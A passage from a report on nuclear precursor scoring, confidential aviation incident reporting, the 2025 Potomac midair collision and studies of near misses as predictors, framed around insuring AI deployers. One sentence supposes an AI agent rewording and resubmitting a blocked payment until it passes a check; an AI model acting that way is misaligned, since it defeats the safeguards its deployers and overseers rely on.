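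Four months later, the South Texas plant lost grid power, and one of its reactors tripped. That event scored only 4 in a million, but it counted as a precursor because the threshold for South Texas is lower. An insurer that added a surcharge for each official precursor would have charged South Texas but not Waterford, whose event was more dangerous.

Waterford reached the list anyway, because one of its diesel generators failed a 24-hour test in October. The NRC provisionally counted this as a precursor that had lasted 94 days. It began in early July, after the March fire in which the plant had needed a generator. The plant filed no event report about the failure, which entered the count through an inspection finding. According to the NRC, plants don't usually have to report the failure of one part of a redundant system. Even a compulsory system can therefore leave out events that matter.

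### Ten years of counts

US nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Screening left 24 potential precursors, and nine of them met the threshold. The Waterford generator case brought the total to ten. At least six of the ten involved emergency generators or their supporting equipment. Generator failures produced 16 precursors over three years, matching the record set in 1990–1992, but Hunter found no statistically significant trend over the decade.

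From 2015 to 2024 the program found 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk. If the NRC had not learned of those two, it would have counted only 3% fewer precursors but measured nearly two-thirds less risk.

The trends offer only limited reassurance. Hunter found no significant change in the number of precursors or in their total risk, and concluded that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The number of precursors partly supports this conclusion, because the program finds about seven a year and a lasting doubling would soon be obvious. But only two events in ten years were important precursors, and they carried most of the risk. The underlying rate of such events could have doubled or halved without any test detecting it.

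A single plant's record contains even less data. About 95 reactors had 74 precursors in ten years, or one per reactor every 13 years. South Texas had one precursor in its history before 2024, then three in a year. If precursors occurred at random across reactors, the chance of three in one year at a given two-reactor site would be about 1 in 1,800, but the chance that some US site would have such a year during the decade would be around one in five. An insurer would have good reason to send an engineer to South Texas but less reason to add a large surcharge.

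The NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. In a separate letter to Congress, it wrote that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal 2025. Significant precursors count as abnormal occurrences, so the year apparently had none. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* adds that 90 of the 95 reactors the agency oversees were in its top performance category.

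### Davis-Besse in 2002

The last significant precursor, at Davis-Besse, dates from February 2002. Nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. Debris could also have blocked the supply of water for emergency cooling, and the high-pressure pumps had a design flaw. The NRC eventually estimated that these problems increased the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The last event to score higher was in 1985, at the same plant.

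The program gave no useful warning of the damaged lid. Reyes (2004), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, told the agency's commissioners in November 2004 that the analysis was still preliminary. Staff had sent it out for review that September, two and a half years after the damage was discovered. To score the event, they had to estimate how likely the lid was to burst, which required laboratory work and new models.

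Similar cracks had already turned up at other plants in fiscal 2001, and Reyes expected five of those events to count as precursors. But staff had tied the scoring of those cracks to the analysis of the damage at Davis-Besse, so it was unfinished too. The reports had reached the NRC on time, but scoring was delayed because the NRC's models didn't cover this type of failure. Failures that existing models don't cover are also the type that an insurer of new technology would meet most often.

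A simpler method, charging extra for plants with many past significant precursors, might have done better. Davis-Besse had six by the end of 1985, so an insurer using this method would have charged it extra in 2002. Its total of seven is the highest of any site in the NRC table. But Davis-Besse is only one plant, picked with hindsight. Its six earlier events involved failures of power, pumps and valves, and it then went more than 16 years without another significant precursor.

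### Checking the estimates

In their first report, published in 1982, the program's analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated that severe core damage would occur 2.3 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, about one-fourteenth as high. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

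Reyes compared later results with the plants' own risk assessments. In those assessments, core damage frequency averaged 6 per 100,000 reactor-years and ranged from 1 per million to 3 per 10,000 across plants. The precursor average for 1993–2002, calculated by dividing the sum of the precursor probabilities by reactor-years, was of the same order of magnitude.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NRC calculates its scores with plant models that it has checked against the plants' own, so an error shared by both would not show up. Reyes also warns against reading the sum as an absolute frequency. The sum leaves out events below the threshold and can count the same danger twice. At the time, it also largely left out fires, floods and other external hazards. Staff therefore used the scores mainly to follow relative trends. The NRC has since added earthquakes and high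 winds to its models, but most of the models still don't cover fires and floods inside the plant.

Actual accidents are a more independent check. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a worldwide range of three to five damaged cores in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or 2 to 5 per 10,000 reactor-years. That is three to eight times the average in the US plants' assessments, although the accidents occurred at reactors that include very different designs. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) also uses historical accidents and notes the same difficulty, that each new accident happens at a plant that differs from the last.

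The gap is wider when accidents are measured by cost. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, the frequency of nuclear events that cost more than $1 billion is underestimated by a factor of about 100. Core damage is a poor proxy for cost, since the Three Mile Island accident damaged the core but released very little radiation. *The fair reward problem* (2019) argues that nuclear regulators should consider severity more systematically, because it varies with the site and the design. An AI insurer would likewise need to know how large a loss each precursor could have caused and how likely that loss was.

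The models have also remained incomplete. According to Reyes, about 20% of the precursors from 1994 to 2002 involved a starting event or type of failure that the plant's own risk assessment did not explicitly include. Some early gaps closed, however. The staff set aside about a quarter of the events in their 1969–1994 database as impractical to analyze, but only two events from the following decade.

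### Slow analyses and changing rules

The program's harshest critic is Dave Lochbaum, who wrote about nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, calls the program "about as useful as an appendix on a mannequin". He argues that the plant and the rest of the industry have already made or planned the necessary repairs by the time an analysis is finished. He knew of no case in which a score had sped up or delayed a remedy.

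Lochbaum's verdict seems too harsh, although the program has been slow at times. In 1984 its analysts skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up, and they did not finish analyzing them until 1997. But after a blackout in August 2003 cut grid power to nine plants in the northeastern US, staff scored the eight resulting precursors within four months of receiving the reports. Reyes says the results went into the NRC's plan for dealing with grid problems. The analysis of the Waterford fire took 15 weeks from the day of the fire. The drawback of this speed is that an analyst may now finish before a report about an overlapping failure arrives, and the NRC doesn't redo completed analyses.

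An insurer needs the score to set its next price. Because it renews most policies once a year, a probability that arrives after four months is still useful, even if the plant has already fixed the fault. The two and a half years at Davis-Besse would be too slow for almost any purpose.

Lochbaum also notes that plants filed 3,861 event reports in 1981, 1,911 in 1991 and 372 in 2001. He attributes the decline largely to NRC rule changes that meant plants no longer had to report many minor events. Precursors made up 0.42% of the events reviewed from 1969 to 2005 and 3.7% in fiscal 2013, and he believes the rule changes explain most of that increase too. Compulsory reporting therefore doesn't keep the reporting rate constant. An insurer that used the number of reports as a leading indicator would have given the industry a large discount mostly because the reporting rules had changed.

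### What AI insurers would have to do without

The program relies on several things that AI insurers mostly lack, starting with a duty to report. The accounting firm from the earlier example generally has no legal duty to tell a regulator about a blocked transfer, and no inspector works in its office. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) cites the NRC's rules as a model because they cover precursors that did no harm. The paper proposes basing an AI provider's reporting duties on the safety claims the provider has made, but acknowledges that this would encourage providers to make as few claims as possible.

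Reactors also resemble one another. US commercial plants use two basic designs, so the first analysts could use one set of event trees for each. Analysts later sorted plants into classes, and by 1994 they had 75 plant-specific models for more than 100 reactors. According to Sattison, a model that is too specific has too little data to support it, while one that is too general is not very informative about any one plant. AI deployers have an advantage here because many use the same few AI models, but the checks around those models differ from firm to firm. Reactors also change slowly, unlike AI models, so an event from 2015 is still informative about a reactor in 2024.

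*The fair reward problem* notes that nuclear power has detailed risk models for individual plants, which most other industries don't. AI insurers have no similar models of how accidents happen, but they could still start. The first nuclear event trees covered only four types of starting event, and analysts improved them as reports came in. An insurer could begin with a few trees for common uses, such as paying invoices or answering customers, as long as it treated the first estimates as very rough.

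Finally, whoever calculates the score must have no stake in the result. The NRC neither runs reactors nor sells insurance, and in 1998 its commissioners insisted that this work stay independent of licensing. With AI, the deployer wants a low score, the developer would prefer to blame the deployer's safeguards, and the insurer may welcome a reason to raise the premium. No public body now scores AI near misses the way the NRC scores reactor events.

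*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear safety regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting its methods. This optimism is easier to justify for the event trees than for the institutions that supply their data.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several groups worked on the event trees, or possible substitutes for them, in 2025 and 2026. Nuclear engineers call this kind of modeling probabilistic risk assessment.

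Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. A neural network has no such parts, its behavior can change with each release, and it may fail in ways nobody has diagrammed. Their framework therefore starts from a structured list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace how each item could lead to harm, then place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide.

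The NRC uses such bands too. For seven of the ten precursors in 2024, its annual report gives no probability, only the label "White" from an inspection, which means an increase of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. A tenfold band like this would be narrower than the range of escalation probabilities in the earlier pricing example.

Another approach comes closer to what an insurer needs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assigns a probability to each step between a hazard and a harm. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the modeler estimates how often an attack or other starting event occurs, the chance that each later step succeeds, and the size of the harm. Historical data provide a baseline without AI. Experts, some simulated by language models, then judge how far an AI system's benchmark results should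 change each number. A computer simulation combines these estimates into a range for expected annual damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this to cyberattacks, using the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the cost in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as a Bayesian prior and updating them as evidence arrives, much as Apostolakis and Mosleh combined expert opinion with the reactor record.

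These projects give a company that insures deployers only part of what the NRC has. They are building models of how harm could happen, but they rely mainly on benchmarks and expert judgment and have no steady supply of precursors to run through the models. Also, the cyberattack model is about criminals who misuse AI, which is a different risk from an agent that pays the wrong supplier.

Jackson and colleagues brought 22 experts together for a workshop and found that they had no agreed structure for a risk model. Incident databases often record that something happened without recording what the AI system contributed, and participants worried that developers publicize their successes more than their failures. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, although ten inputs form 45 pairs that could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified.

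An insurer of ordinary deployers may have an easier job than these groups because it doesn't need to explain why the agent makes mistakes. It can count wrong drafts, as the NRC counts reactor trips, and model only the conventional safeguards that come after them.

This shortcut works only if the agent doesn't interfere with the barriers. A reactor won't try to get around its safety systems, but an AI agent trying to finish its task may respond to a blocked payment by rewording the request and resubmitting it until it passes the check.

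## The record of confidential incident reporting in aviation

Unlike nuclear plants, most AI deployers have no duty to report their faults, so an insurer would depend largely on voluntary reports to learn about near misses. US aviation has collected such reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Aviation also has automatic recordings of where aircraft flew, which give some idea of how much the voluntary reports leave out.

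### How the system began

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

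The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with its own reporting program. According to General Aviation News (2012), nobody filed a report. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licenses. According to a statement quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognized that these powers "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the system.

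Pilots file most of the reports, but air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and dispatchers also file them. They can describe an event, such as a near collision, or a standing hazard, such as a confusing airport sign. Each form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Two experts read each report within three days and, if the danger is urgent, alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA then removes the names of people and companies, makes the date and time less specific, and returns the strip to the reporter, keeping no record of their identity. The cleaned report can then go into a public database. Twelve other countries have similar systems, and several proposals would create one for AI.

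### What the immunity covers

The returned strip is also a receipt, and it can save a pilot's license. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, it can still record the violation, but Hooey lists four conditions under which it will not impose a fine or a suspension:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
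- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when he or she learned of it or should have.

A separate regulation prohibits the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. The system excludes both, so it collects only near misses and hazards.

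These promises restrict only the FAA. They would not stop an injured passenger from suing or an insurer from raising a premium. That matters little to a pilot whose name NASA has removed, but a company that reported its own AI failures would have to worry about both.

### Whether immunity brings in more reports

The FAA had tried a broader immunity once before. For all of 1968, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. One pilot's report therefore also protected the other pilot and the controller. The FAA had invited voluntary reports since 1959 but believed that fear of punishment was keeping many people silent, as it explained in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968).

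The FAA eventually extended the promise to the end of 1971. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) gives a reason that would also matter to an insurer. The agency kept the reporting terms the same so that it could measure the effect of changes it was considering to make collisions less likely. Neither notice gives the number of reports before or during the program. A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the FAA made other changes in 1968. It issued a postage-free form and offered to keep reports from the public, but its controllers also stopped asking pilots whether they meant to file an official report, which may have reduced reporting.

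The most dramatic figures come from Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that made reports from aviation staff confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Reports to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system. But the law also made reporting compulsory, with penalties for staff who didn't report incidents, and Naviair ran a campaign to explain the system to its controllers. Any of these changes could have produced much of the increase.

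The danger in Danish airspace surely did not rise 60-fold in a year, as the number of reports did. If the number of events stayed roughly constant, Naviair had previously heard about fewer than 2% of the events its staff would report under the new rules. Many of the additional reports probably described minor problems, so the earlier reporting rate for serious events may have been higher.

The FAA's program after the TWA crash failed, but NASA's version succeeded in the same industry only a year or so later. The most obvious difference was who received the reports. This isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a promise of immunity does little if people distrust the recipient. If an insurer offered not to penalize near misses, its customers would have to trust the company that sets their premiums.

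### Why the reports can't give a rate

The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*. The aviation news service AIN (2025) puts the 2025 average at 11,000 a month, or about 130,000 a year. An older estimate in the handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* assumed about 30,000 a year, at a cost of roughly $100 each. Reports have therefore more than quadrupled, but flying has not become four times as dangerous. Filing has become easier, since over 99% of reports now arrive electronically, and airlines' own reporting programs can pass reports on to NASA.

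A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025. The foundation suggested that flying might have become safer, that the drop might be seasonal, or that fewer employees might be taking part. AIN considers lower participation more likely, because reports to NASA stayed high.

The immunity also affects which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file within ten days, while one who sees an equally dangerous situation but has broken no rule has only a sense of duty as a motive. AOPA reported in 2018 that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with infractions, which implies that most did. An analyst who treated the database as a representative sample of everything that goes wrong would therefore overestimate the share of problems that involve a broken rule.

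The database also leaves out many reports. InvestigateWest, a news organization, once found that staff fully processed and published only 20% of reports, on a budget that had been flat since 1997. NASA doesn't investigate most of the reported events, so nobody checks those details. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ from flight recorder data.

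For these reasons, the FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends or how problems are distributed, and recommends using them to find hazards to study further. NASA agrees. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, the system's founder, who wrote that its value lay in reading the narratives and "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events."

After the FAA fired most of the country's air traffic controllers during a strike in 1981, it often cited a falling number of near-midair-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never been entered in the agency's database. The FAA then raised its counts from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. The number of near misses had actually been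 rising since the strike.

For an insurer, anonymous reports are most useful in building the event trees described earlier. If crews from several airlines describe the same confusing approach to the same airport, the insurer has found a path to an accident that its model may lack, and it can reconsider the price for every airline that lands there. It still needs another source for how often the problem occurs. It also can't use the reports for experience rating, because NASA removes the airlines' names. If the names were kept, crews would probably file many fewer reports.

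### A collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It was circling toward runway 33, a shorter runway that controllers used to relieve the main one. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted path that passed under the approach to runway 33. Helicopters there could fly no higher than 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the riverbank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap shrank if the helicopter drifted out over the water.

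After a year-long investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, and the instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and would stay clear. He was probably looking at a different aircraft. Radio problems kept the crew from hearing that the jet was circling and that they should pass behind it. Their altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low, so they believed they were under the ceiling. The jet's collision-avoidance system announced traffic about 20 seconds before impact, but it didn't tell the pilots to climb or descend, because its designers had suppressed those commands near the ground to avoid false alarms. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

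Evidence of the danger had been building up for years in separate places:

| Record of close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Number | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports, 1988–2024 | 33 | Anyone |
| Pilots' reports to their airlines, February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | Each airline; ASIAS |
| Controllers' compulsory reports, March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | FAA; ASIAS |
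| Army near-miss reports, October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Commands from airliners' collision-avoidance systems, 2021–2024 | 78 | Each airline; ASIAS |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically, October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA; ASIAS |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, same period | 85 | FAA; ASIAS |

ASIAS pools safety data from the FAA and more than 250 other participants, including 45 airlines. Participants can request combined figures, but the program doesn't evaluate individual events.

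The table allows a rough estimate of the reporting rate. Another FAA radar system recorded helicopters on Route 4 and a connecting route coming within 500 feet of an airliner an average of 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year with their airlines, and the ASRS database gained about one a year. Even if every airline report described one of these closest encounters, pilots reported at most about a quarter of them. Some crews never noticed the other aircraft. Others had it in sight and were legally keeping clear by eye, so they may have thought there was nothing to report.

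The reports nevertheless described the problems accurately. Pilots and controllers had reported helicopters above their ceiling, missing traffic warnings, confusion around runway 33, and the strain when one controller handled both helicopters and airplanes. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision. Nine months earlier, an airline pilot had told ASRS about passing 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned, and had asked for better separation.

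### Why no one acted

After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport formally proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members of the group told the NTSB that they never received a formal answer, although one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The group later asked the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them at the site of the later collision. The FAA declined because its charting rules allowed hotspots only for hazards on the ground.

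The FAA's air traffic organization had access to nearly all the data in the table. Its software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. The agency did not routinely add up the radar encounters or track how high helicopters flew. When it did check, it found that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 over 13 months had exceeded the ceiling at least once.

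The Army knew much less. Its pilots hardly used its near-miss system, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the collision. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or routinely look at the FAA's public data. When a helicopter set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit, the helicopter's operator often never found out. One operator that learned of its role changed its procedures. PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports and alarms, but it could not see the FAA's radar data, and it had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters.

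An FAA order required an annual review of the helicopter routes, though the agency could not produce a record of any such review for Washington, so the lack of a duty to read the data does not fully explain what happened. But unlike the nuclear regulator's analysts, nobody in Washington had to turn the 15,214 encounters into a number that someone would have to defend.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cited the FAA's placement of the route and its failures to review the data and to act on warnings. It also cited overreliance on pilots to see and avoid one another, as well as errors by the helicopter crew, the control tower and the Army. The FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts on March 14, 2025, about six weeks after the collision and nearly 12 years after the near miss that led controllers to ask for a change.

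### How clear the warning was

The count of 15,214 close encounters would not have been enough on its own to estimate how likely a collision was. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on the data, points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was no standard definition of a close encounter and that early estimates conflicted. A tighter definition reduces the total to 85. Neither count includes a collision, so the chance that an encounter becomes one remains almost unknown. By the rule of three, 15,214 encounters without a collision are consistent with a chance as high as 1 in 5,000 per encounter, or nearly one collision a year, but also with a chance of one in a million, or one collision every two centuries.

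One leading indicator, the rate of commands from collision-avoidance systems, would have misled an insurer into treating Washington as safer than average. The systems issued 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7, and 113 of the 257 airports that the FAA tracked had higher rates. But the systems suppress their commands below 900 feet, so they issued none where jets and helicopters came closest together.

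Combining the counts with the layout of the route would have given a better warning. The design left about 75 feet between aircraft at best, and half of the helicopters on that stretch flew too high at some point. An engineer with those two facts could have recommended moving the route without knowing the exact probability of a collision.

### Flight data that nobody has to report

Airlines also analyze data from their aircraft's recorders, a practice known as flight data monitoring. Software searches each flight for departures from set limits, such as an unstable approach or a command from the collision-avoidance system, and staff investigate the results. Pilots can't withhold this data, so the reporting rate for events that the software recognizes is close to 100% and isn't affected by changes in law or management.

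The Army had no such program for its helicopters. A Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. The NTSB thinks Army safety staff would probably have discovered the altitude violations if they had analyzed this kind of data, and might then have noticed the altimeter errors. It recommended that the Army start a program. It also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and tell operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in one.

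Automatic recording also has gaps. Nearly all airline flights record the collision-avoidance system's commands, but only about 42% record the milder traffic alerts, which work at lower altitudes than the commands do. Researchers who analyzed 366 commands near Washington could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. Radar can't show whether two pilots had each other in sight, and recorders don't capture why a crew made a mistake, so investigators still need people's accounts. Airlines also limit sharing by treating their recorder data as proprietary, and PSA waited three to six months for its submissions to appear in the pooled figures.

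AI deployers may find it easier to start than the Army did, because software can log its own activity with little effort. The accounting firm's payment system could record the blocked transfer in March whether or not the clerk mentioned it, and the insurer could ask for a monthly count. The count would include only the wrong transfers that a check detected, so it would miss any that matched a supplier's file the agent had already corrupted.

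## Studies of whether near misses predict severe accidents

Researchers have studied mines, airlines, building sites and cars to test whether severe events are more common when there are more minor events, the equivalent of the accounting firm's blocked transfers. Some found this link, and others found fewer deaths when minor events were more frequent.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones came from the insurance industry. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at an American insurance company, concluded from tens of thousands of accident reports that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. He drew these numbers as a triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, count his theory among the most enduring in accident prevention,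 although nobody can check his figures because the original data are no longer available.

Some people read the triangle as a fixed ratio. If they were right, an insurer could skip the event trees and assign every mishap the same probability of escalating, about 1 in 330. Others take it to mean only that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so a site with many of one will tend to have many of the other, whatever the ratio.

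The data have not supported a fixed ratio. In 1966 Frank Bird used 1.7 million accident reports to produce a different triangle, with 10 minor injuries and 600 near misses for each serious injury. British data from the 1990s gave 2,754 minor injuries for each death, while in confined spaces there were only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death, because someone who passes out inside a tank, for example, rarely escapes with a minor injury.

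The triangle's shape is also very weak evidence that preventing minor accidents would prevent severe ones. If an office has 300 paper cuts in a year and a refinery has one explosion, their combined record forms a triangle, but fewer paper cuts would not have prevented the explosion.

Shared causes are more plausible. Heinrich had reason to believe in them because he attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by workers, and careless workers could easily cause both cut fingers and deaths. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety specialist Fred Manuele says that this figure did more harm than anything else in Heinrich's work, because it focused prevention on workers instead of the system they work in. Manuele also argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from smaller events.

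### Deaths and near misses at 27,446 mines

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle using data from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012. For each mine and year, they counted injuries by severity and "reportable noninjuries", events such as roof falls, fires and hoist failures that hurt nobody but that mines must report by law. They checked whether the same mine had a death the following year. At least one death occurred in 668 mine-years, or roughly one in 300, an estimate based on how long the mines were active.

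The table shows how one additional event multiplied the odds of a death in the next year:

| Additional event | On its own | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Less serious reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

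Most of the unadjusted effect comes from size, since mines with more workers have more near misses and more deaths. After the adjustment, near misses still had some predictive value, but Yorio and Moore could detect none for ordinary injuries. At 2% each, ten additional near misses raise the odds of a death by about 22% (95% range roughly 10% to 34%), which is enough to affect a premium.

In the year before a death, mines had a raw average of 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked, nearly seven times the 0.18 in other years. The rate of injuries with lost days was only about twice as high. But only about one near miss in 20 came from a mine that had a death the following year, so treating each near miss as a warning of a death would produce many false alarms.

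Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between severity levels, and their arithmetic illustrates why one is hard to determine. They calculate that it would take about 83 near misses to match the effect of one disabling injury, by adding 8% increases until they reach 663%. But effects multiply in this type of model, so 25 near misses would be enough, or 16 with the adjusted figures.

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) broke the same events down by cause. Powered haulage means trucks, conveyors and other machines that move material.

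| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of injuries with lost or restricted days | Share of near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage | 28.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 11.3% | Not in top ten |
| Slip or fall | 9.8% | 24.7% | Not in top ten |
| Dust explosion | 9.3% | Not in top ten | 3.9% |
| Roof fall | 8.8% | 3.4% | 73.2% |
| Handling material | Not in top ten | 33.7% | Not in top ten |

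Ordinary injuries may have lost their predictive value because their most common cause, handling material, rarely kills anyone. A roof fall that hits nobody is much closer to a fatal accident. Yorio and Moore note that the 16,445 falls of the roof or face (the wall of rock where miners are digging) in their data could easily have killed someone. The leading cause of death hardly appears among the near misses, because mines must by law report a collapsed roof but not a haul truck that stops just short of a miner.

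Roof falls made up most of the count, yet it predicted deaths in general. One possible explanation is that badly managed mines have more accidents of every kind, which would support the idea of shared causes. Another is that the count simply identified underground mines. Nearly half the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations, which don't usually have a roof to fall, and Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine.

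An insurer already knows which mines are underground and charges them accordingly through the class premium. Near misses would improve the price only if they distinguished riskier underground mines from safer ones, and the published models don't test that. Moore and colleagues did not run separate models for each cause because there were too few deaths.

### Airlines and building sites

The best-known evidence against near misses as predictors of severe accidents comes from aviation. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. It measured each airline's risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed, so a crash that killed 20% of those on board counted as one-fifth of a crash that killed everyone. It correlated this risk with the airline's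 rate of less serious events per 100,000 departures.

All the correlations were negative: airlines with more nonfatal events tended to have lower death risks. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone, −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. Barnett and Wang concluded that data on nonfatal events don't help to measure an airline's current safety, although they thought safety staff should learn from every such event.

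Another of their results weakens this conclusion. They compared the seven large airlines that had national networks before deregulation, plus a few that closed, from 1987 to 1996. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others combined, but in the previous decade it had been about one-fifth of theirs. If all these airlines had been equally safe, one of them would still have had such a large share of the losses by chance about 11% of the time. Barnett and Wang therefore found no statistically significant evidence that any of the airlines was more dangerous than another.

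If the airlines really were equally safe, no indicator could have predicted which of them would crash. The correlations are also too small to be statistically significant in such a small group. Even with 20 airlines, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 in either direction to meet the usual standard. The comparison shows that fatal crashes were too rare to rank big US airlines by safety, not that near misses are uninformative.

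Barnett and Wang mention that from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at the major US airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. An insurer that based its prices on the reported rate would have raised them as flying became safer.

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, found a similar pattern in Finnish construction. They compared fatal and nonfatal accident rates in construction and in manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In construction, the fatal rate tended to be higher when the nonfatal rate was lower, and the relationship was statistically significant. The death rate also rose when construction volume fell. They took this as support for the view that different types of accident have different causes, but cautioned that social factors affect which nonfatal accidents enter the statistics.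 The data cover whole industries, so they can't show whether builders with many minor accidents were safer than their competitors.

### Crashes and near-crashes on the road

Driving studies avoid much of the reporting problem because cameras and sensors record the events. One of the first studies tracked 100 cars around Washington, DC, and northern Virginia for a year, over about 2 million miles. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from this study, or about 11 near-crashes for every crash. In a near-crash, the driver avoids a collision by suddenly braking, steering or accelerating.

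*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, a report for the US road safety regulator, examined the same experiment and found that factors that often contributed to near-crashes generally contributed to crashes too. This is fairly direct evidence of shared causes. Adding near-crashes to the data gives researchers many more events to study, but the report found that risk estimates from the combined data were consistently too low.

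For example, suppose attentive drivers get into 12 dangerous situations and crash in one of them, while distracted drivers get into 24 over the same distance and crash in four. Distraction quadruples the risk of a crash, but the combined count of crashes and near misses only doubles, because it leaves out the effect of distraction on a driver's chance of recovering.

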